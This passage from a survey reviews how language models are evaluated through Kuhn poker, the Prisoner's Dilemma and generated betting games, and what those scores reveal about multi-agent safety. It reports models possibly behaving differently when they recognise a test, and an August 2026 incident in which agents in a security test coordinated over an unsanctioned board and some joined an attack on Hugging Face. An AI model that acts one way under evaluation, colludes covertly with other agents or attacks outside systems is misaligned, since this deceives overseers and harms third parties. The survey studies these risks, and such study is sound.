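Other researchers have trained language models on Kuhn poker without any safety penalties. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model by having it play Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and a simple negotiation game against itself. The only reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They aimed to improve general reasoning, not strategic safety.

The method keeps a running average of past results for each game and seat, and subtracts it from the new result:

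- new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × result
- advantage = result − new average

Subtracting each seat's average result keeps the training from counting the first player's built-in disadvantage in Kuhn poker as bad play. Like SEPO's penalty, this average is shared by many games, so subtracting it hardly changes which moves the training favours in the long run. Here that is intended, because the subtraction is meant to reduce noise. Without this step, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

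The trained models played Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that did not learn during the matches:

| Player | Win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|
| Model before self-play | 21.5% |
| Random moves | 31.3% |
| After self-play on Kuhn poker | 48.5% |
| After self-play on all three games | 53.9% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 48.5% |

Self-play on Kuhn poker alone more than doubled the win rate, but only to the level of an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. The untrained model did worse than random play, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give legal answers.

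Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, which they interpret as learning to exploit it. In self-play, the model won 50% to 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, and they interpret this as steady progress against an improving opponent. The rate would also be near 50% if the model had stopped improving or kept cycling between strategies that beat one another. The main results don't include exploitability, which could distinguish these cases in Kuhn poker.

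*EpiAgent* (2026) tests training on winnings more directly, by comparing it with a method that also trains the model to read its opponent. Each match has five hands of Kuhn poker. A prompt secretly assigns each player one of four styles: balanced, aggressive, conservative or a "calling station" that rarely folds. The full agent guesses its opponent's style, then chooses a move. Training alternates between these two steps. The reward for a guess depends on how well it predicts the opponent's next move, so the agent never needs to see the true style during training.

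The comparison agent learned from match results alone, with a penalty of 3 for an illegal move. Training raised its average reward when playing second from −0.80 to −0.01, mostly because the share of matches in which it made an illegal move fell from 22.5% to 0.06%. In matches without illegal moves, its average reward rose only from −0.19 to −0.03, so learning the rules accounts for roughly four-fifths of the overall gain.

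The full agent averaged 0.04 in legal matches. When it played second against the agent trained on results alone, it averaged 0.096, but with a standard deviation of 0.145, so the evidence that it plays better head to head is weak. A different test gives a clearer sign that its guesses matter. The researchers replaced them with random ones or with the opponent's true style, in matches against an untrained model:

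| Information about the opponent's style | Playing second | Playing first |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| Agent's own guess | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True style | 0.232 | 0.195 |

Unlike some models in the earlier belief experiments, this agent appears to use what it infers. The same skill lets it exploit opponents. If it correctly identifies a conservative player, it can bluff more often, and nothing in its reward discourages this.

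The reward also changes which play is best. A player gets 1 point for having the most chips after five hands, however small the lead. Suppose the players are level before the last hand, and one of them faces a bet with a Queen. Folding loses the match for certain, so calling is right if there is any chance of a bluff. In a single hand played for chips, a player should call only if the probability that the opponent holds a Jack is above 1/4. An agent that always called with a Queen could therefore be playing the last hand perfectly and still look exploitable by the usual measure. To measure its true exploitability, an evaluator would have to record its choices separately for each hand and each possible difference in chips. The evaluator would also have to control for the assigned style, since the strategy being measured changes when the prompt tells the agent to fold often.

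## What a score in these games says about real multi-agent systems

Suppose a company's purchasing agent plays something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated dilemma and loses almost nothing to a best response in Kuhn poker. Its developer can conclude that it will behave as well among other companies' agents only if several assumptions hold. The agent must have worked out its moves rather than remembered them, and it must have cooperated by choice rather than because it overlooked the alternative. It must also behave the same way when the wording or stakes change and when nobody is testing it. Finally, the games must contain whatever could go wrong in the company's market. Researchers have examined most of these assumptions, and the results are largely discouraging.

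### Familiar games and new ones

A language model trained on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments can play tit-for-tat without understanding why it works, and one trained on Kuhn's solution can bluff with a Jack one time in three.

Kuhn poker allows a simple check for this, because the correct bluffing rate changes with the size of the bet. If the evaluator cuts the bet to half the ante, the correct rate for the second player falls from one Jack in three to one in five. A model that still bluffs with one in three may be repeating the published answer.

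Disguising a game, as Piche and colleagues did with the dilemma, is less reliable because a model can recognise the game from its structure. When Cobben and colleagues tested whether models could identify which of six games they were shown, GPT-5.1 was right in 97% of cases and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 91%.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new games instead. All are two-player betting games with hidden cards, like Kuhn poker. The program randomly chooses the deck, the hand sizes, the order of betting and any extra rounds, then assembles a rulebook from prewritten sentences. It rejects games that run too long or favour one seat too heavily. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers picked 50 of these that differed widely from one another.

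In one of these games, each player gets three cards from a pack of eight and can look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. If either player holds a pair, both make a further secret choice after the betting. The higher total wins, with a bonus for a pair of Jacks and a penalty for each King. A model cannot have memorised the solution to such a game, but it can still apply what it knows about betting games in general, which is the skill Shadarevian and colleagues want to measure.

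Twelve language models played 40,412 matches of one deal each, swapping seats to even out luck with the cards. Each model has a strength rating in chips, and the difference between two models' ratings is the predicted average margin per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, came first with +0.72. Meta's much older Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56, so Astra should beat it by an average of 3.28 chips per deal. The top few models are too close to rank with confidence.

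The researchers also solved 27 of the games and had ten of the models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. But a player can break even against an equilibrium opponent and still be easy to exploit, like the Caller in Kuhn poker.

Shadarevian and colleagues separately tested situations where equilibrium play requires randomness, giving each model the same prompt ten times. Astra varied its answer in only 9% of them. An opponent who knew how Astra played these situations could gain about 0.02 chips per deal, compared with 0.13 against the weakest models. The calculation assumes that the model plays every other decision perfectly, so the true exploitability could be higher.

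One of the generated games closely resembles Kuhn poker, with three cards, but both players know who holds the Queen. Astra worked out the equilibrium, which includes frequent bluffs with the Jack. Llama always called with the Queen, and Astra lost six chips on each failed bluff. GPT-5.4 folded its Queens, which happened to be right because the other models hardly ever bluffed. Astra's strength in this game was −0.95. Even in a game nobody had seen before, a model could therefore lose points by applying the theory, depending on its opponents.

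To test whether models succeeded by recognising poker, the researchers measured each game's distance from Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em. If the frontier models relied on remembered poker, their lead should shrink as the games became less like it. Instead, their lead grew by about 0.3 chips per standard deviation of distance, and distance made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for the games' complexity. This test is indirect because it compares new games with one another, rather than comparing a model's play in a new game with its play in Kuhn poker.

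The ranking also carried over to other games. Shadarevian and colleagues predicted each model's strength in ten further games from the same program before any model had played them. The predicted order matched the results almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.96). For six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88.

These scores measure how well a model wins, which might worry a safety evaluator, because the models best able to protect themselves may also take the most from others. In the negotiation, higher-ranked models kept more for themselves (a rank correlation of 0.82), while the total value of the deals followed the ranking less closely (0.54). With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away.

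### The same game in other numbers and other words

Multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the same positive number leaves all best responses and equilibria unchanged. An agent that only maximizes its payoff should therefore play as before, which gives researchers a clear prediction to test.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in ten-round games in English and Vietnamese, with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Cooperation changed with the stakes, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the model.

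The paper's description of the game contains errors. It ranks the payoffs 10 > 6 > 2 > 0, as if more were better, and calls option A defection. But if the numbers are gains, option B always earns more, so B would be defection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, treats the same numbers as penalties, which makes the labels correct. The 2025 paper also swaps two cells in the 0.1 version. As printed, that version isn't a dilemma under either reading, because each player's best move also leads to the best joint result. This is probably a misprint, but a prompt with the same error would give the agents a different game.

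In the much larger follow-up, five commercial models each played against themselves in five languages, with penalties set at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original. Each agent's instructions also described it as either cooperative or selfish. Ten repeats of every combination made 10,000 games of ten rounds each.

Cooperation shifted substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average across models would describe none of them. The effect of telling models they were selfish or cooperative also depended on the scale. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when told they were cooperative. A developer who tested these instructions at only one scale could be wrong about which one produces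 more cooperation at another.

Han and colleagues also found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, so a high cooperation rate in these games is poor evidence of reciprocity. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the numbers as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward, so part of any difference between languages could come from these contradictory instructions.

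Sensitivity to scale can be rational. Han and colleagues point out that the prediction of no change assumes the agent cares only about the stated penalties, and that people also respond to the size of the stakes. Someone might cheat for a thousand dollars but not for a cent. Whatever the reason for the sensitivity, a company can't use a cooperation rate measured with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 to predict how its agent will treat a contract worth millions.

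The way a game is described also affects how it is played. People make different choices when an experimenter presents the same game as a Wall Street venture rather than a community project. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 also adjusted their play to both a game's structure and its description.

GT-HarmBench, a benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison between a story and a bare game. Models read about a high-stakes situation and make a single choice between two actions. In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must either commit to limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and filtered them for realism and correct structure. Two people sorted 30 of them by game and agreed on 26.

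The benchmark counts a result as socially beneficial if the two players' choices give the highest possible total payoff. Across 15 models, this happened in 61% of the 1,535 scenarios. Cobben and colleagues' abstract describes an earlier version with 2,009 scenarios and a rate of 62%. In the current version's Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, both players cooperated 47% of the time on average, but the rate varied greatly between models.

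The researchers then removed the stories and gave the models only the payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B. The table compares the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its last column shows how often each model could identify which of the benchmark's six games it had been given.

| Model | Both cooperate, with the story | Both cooperate, payoffs only | Identifies the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% | not reported |
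| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 97% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 91% |

Mutual cooperation nearly disappeared without the stories in 12 of the 14 models tested both with and without them. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast, the most and least cooperative models in the stories, were indistinguishable without them. Even adding numerical payoffs to a story made the models somewhat more selfish, and socially beneficial results became about 11 percentage points less common in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

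A bare one-round dilemma is therefore a poor guide to how these models act in a described situation. This may not carry over to the repeated dilemma, because repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, and the benchmark has no repeated games. The stories aren't a neutral measure of character either. The weapons scenario mentions accidents, moral costs and public fear, which all encourage a cautious answer.

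The benchmark's score also doesn't show when one model exploits another. In its main results, each model plays both sides. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated on both sides in 98% of the dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast defected on both sides in 91%. If the two were paired, Claude would therefore cooperate while Grok defected in at least 89% of scenarios. Cobben and colleagues calculated such mixed pairings for all the models and found that Claude's rate of mutual cooperation fell by 44 percentage points. They don't report separately how often it would be exploited. The total payoff also counts only the two players, so the score for the weapons scenario leaves out the civilians in it.

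The researchers tried five ways of changing the situation, such as letting players exchange messages or sign contracts. A trusted mediator helped most, raising the share of socially beneficial results by 31 percentage points. However, the mediator's message recommends a specific action, so a model could improve just by following it. In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, as many models drove straight when told in the prompt that the other driver would swerve.

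### Cooperation without understanding

Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, cooperated with itself in 77% of the dilemma stories, slightly more often than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But it identified the game in only 11% of cases, worse than random guessing among six games, and the equilibrium in only 16%. If an agent doesn't understand what it could gain by defecting, its cooperation doesn't show that it would give up that gain.

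Llama 3.2 3B's defection without the stories was no more meaningful. One of the six games, No Conflict, has an option that is best for both players. The model chose it every time with the story and never when given only the payoffs. Yet in Coordination, where the players only have to choose the same thing, its success rose from 73% with the story to 100% without it. The simplest explanation is that, without the stories, it chose the same label every time. In the dilemma that label happened to mean defection, so the habit looked like perfectly rational play, much as OLMo's constant passing scored well in Kuhn poker.

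The table only partly supports the worry that such cooperation will disappear as models improve. GPT-5.1 identified the games far better than GPT-4o and cooperated much less, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet was nearly as good at identifying them and cooperated in three-quarters of the stories. Cobben and colleagues found no consistent relationship between capability and socially beneficial choices.

An evaluator can tell whether a model cooperates by choice or because it can't exploit its opponent by first asking it to win. If the model can exploit an unconditional cooperator when told to maximise its points, its cooperation under ordinary instructions is more likely to be a choice. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this kind of competence on five of their solved games by giving models a computer opponent's complete strategy and scoring their replies from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for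 the best. The three frontier models scored between 0.98 and 1.02 (luck can push a score above 1), while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53. When the opponent's strategy was hidden, two of the frontier models fell to 0.81 and 0.71, and Llama stayed at 0.53.

Models like these can evidently exploit an opponent they understand, so if they don't exploit a weak player in another test, it's probably not because they can't.

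### Recognising a test

A table of payoffs followed by a request to choose A or B doesn't look like ordinary work. Needham and co-authors (2025) reported that language models often know when somebody is evaluating them. If a model behaves better when it knows this, it will cooperate more in the dilemma than in real use. The effect on Kuhn poker is harder to predict, because a model trying to make a good impression has to guess whether the evaluator would rather see it win or avoid bluffing.

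Cobben and colleagues checked their own benchmark for this problem. They had another language model read the reasoning of ten of the tested models and look for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model.

The result is mildly reassuring about detailed scenarios, but the method can detect only what a model writes down. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without indicating that this affected its behaviour. The figure also doesn't cover bare payoff tables, which are presumably easier to recognise as tests.

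Comparing a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a realistic task would more directly examine whether recognising a test changes how it plays. But the two prompts would need different wording, and the experiments with stories and payoff scales show that wording alone can greatly change a model's play. An evaluator would need several versions of each prompt to show that recognising the test caused the difference.

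### What neither game contains

Even when a player is stable, competent and unsuspecting, its play shows only behaviour that the game allows. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security test. The agents should have had no contact with one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

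Neither the dilemma nor Kuhn poker could have given warning of this, because neither offers an agent a hidden channel, a crowd of other agents or any action its designers didn't list. The newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps in the classic games, but not these:

| Feature | Repeated dilemma | Kuhn poker | Cobben and colleagues | Shadarevian and colleagues, 50 betting games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
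| More than two agents | No | Only in the three-player version | No | No |
| Actions outside a fixed list | No | No | No | No |
| Private channels between agents | No | No | No | No |
| Private information | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payoffs the agent must judge for itself | No | No | Yes, from the story | No |
| People outside the game | No | No | In the story, not the score | No |
| Repeated contact | Yes | Possible | No | No |

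Agents in these games cannot switch partners and have no audience, and these limits can change what good behaviour in the game means. An agent that can leave for another partner has less need to retaliate than one that must play the same opponent for a hundred rounds. An agent with a reputation to protect may treat one customer well because others are watching.

The dilemma also simplifies real interactions by telling each player exactly how much its partner loses from a defection. A purchasing agent usually doesn't know whether a price it demands will cut into the seller's profit or put the seller out of business, so it could cause harm that it would have avoided with better information. Because players in the dilemma already know the payoffs, the game can't test whether an agent would try to find out how much harm it might do.

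In these games, each agent also plays for its own points. A real purchasing agent acts for an employer, and may have to choose between following the employer's instructions and treating a seller fairly.

### Measuring one property at a time

Because of problems like these, some researchers in cooperative AI have concluded that more experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma will reveal little about advanced agents. They argue that more complex scenarios would have a different problem, because when an agent failed, an evaluator might not be able to tell whether it was unwilling to cooperate or unable to reason. They propose instead measuring the individual properties that lead agents to cooperate or fight.

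Two kinds of research would together let an evaluator predict how an agent will affect a system without simulating the whole system. One varies a property of the agents and observes how the outcomes of their interactions change. The other measures how much of that property a given agent has.

The proposed list has 27 properties, in five groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Willingness to help others at a cost; a wish to finish ahead of others; patience |
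| Understanding itself and others | Predicting other agents; judging whom to trust |
| Communication and commitment | Keeping promises; making credible ones; coercion; deception |
| Norms | Recognising and following social rules; supporting sanctions against those who break them |
| Strategy | Pursuing goals consistently; finding improvements that benefit everyone; being hard to exploit |

Some of these are capabilities (things an agent can do), and others are propensities (things it tends to do). The distinction matters most for deception, because an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so.

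A property on the list can be good in one setting and bad in another. For example, keeping promises to one's own disadvantage is welcome in a supplier but harmful in a member of a price-fixing ring.

An evaluator can test one property with many unrelated tasks, which makes it easier to see whether a result depends on one prompt. Some of these tasks could look less like tests. For example, to test whether an agent keeps its promises, an evaluator could give it a routine assignment in which it agrees to a delivery date, then offer it a better deal that would delay the delivery.

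The approach has its own weaknesses. If researchers omit or badly define an important property, their predictions could be wrong however carefully they measure the rest. The properties also depend on one another. An agent's assumptions about strangers partly determine how easily others can exploit it, and how well it understands others affects whether they believe its promises. Current models' tendencies come largely from training to be helpful and harmless, so they may be a poor guide to future agents trained differently. Measured properties may also be no more stable across wordings than cooperation rates.

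### What small games are still good for

The same researchers allow that simulated dilemmas could be used to test predictions. An evaluator would first measure some properties, predict how agents with those properties will play, and then run the game. If the prediction failed, the evaluator would need to add a property to the list or define one better. This is a more modest use than certifying an agent as safe because it cooperated.

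Small games can also measure some of the properties directly, such as patience, which is how much an agent values a point in the next round compared with a point now. If δ is this weight and w is the chance of another round, the earlier condition for cooperation against grim trigger, w ≥ 1/2, becomes wδ ≥ 1/2.

The evaluator can raise w in steps and record the value at which the agent starts to cooperate. If that value is 0.8, the agent is acting as if δ were 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A fully patient agent would start to cooperate at w = 0.5.

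The estimate assumes that the agent wants only points. An impatient agent that disliked taking advantage of others might start cooperating at the same value of w as a patient, selfish one. A second task, in which the agent alone chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later, would help distinguish the two. Results from the game can also show that the estimate is meaningless for a particular model. GPT-4o mini cooperated slightly more, rather than less, when Payne and Alloui-Cros made matches much shorter, so its play gave no sign of the threshold that the formula requires.

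The payoff-scaling experiment worked for a similar reason. The dilemma is simple enough for the theory to give an exact prediction, so Han and colleagues could treat every systematic change in play as a departure from the theory. In a realistic negotiation, multiplying all the prices by a thousand might change what a sensible agent should do, so the same result would be much harder to interpret.

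Larger games are harder to solve exactly. Shadarevian and colleagues couldn't solve most of their remaining 23 games on a single machine, and the games that separated the models most were among those too large to solve. They could rank the models on the unsolved games only by having them play one another, so those rankings depend on which models took part, unlike an agent's exploitability in Kuhn poker.
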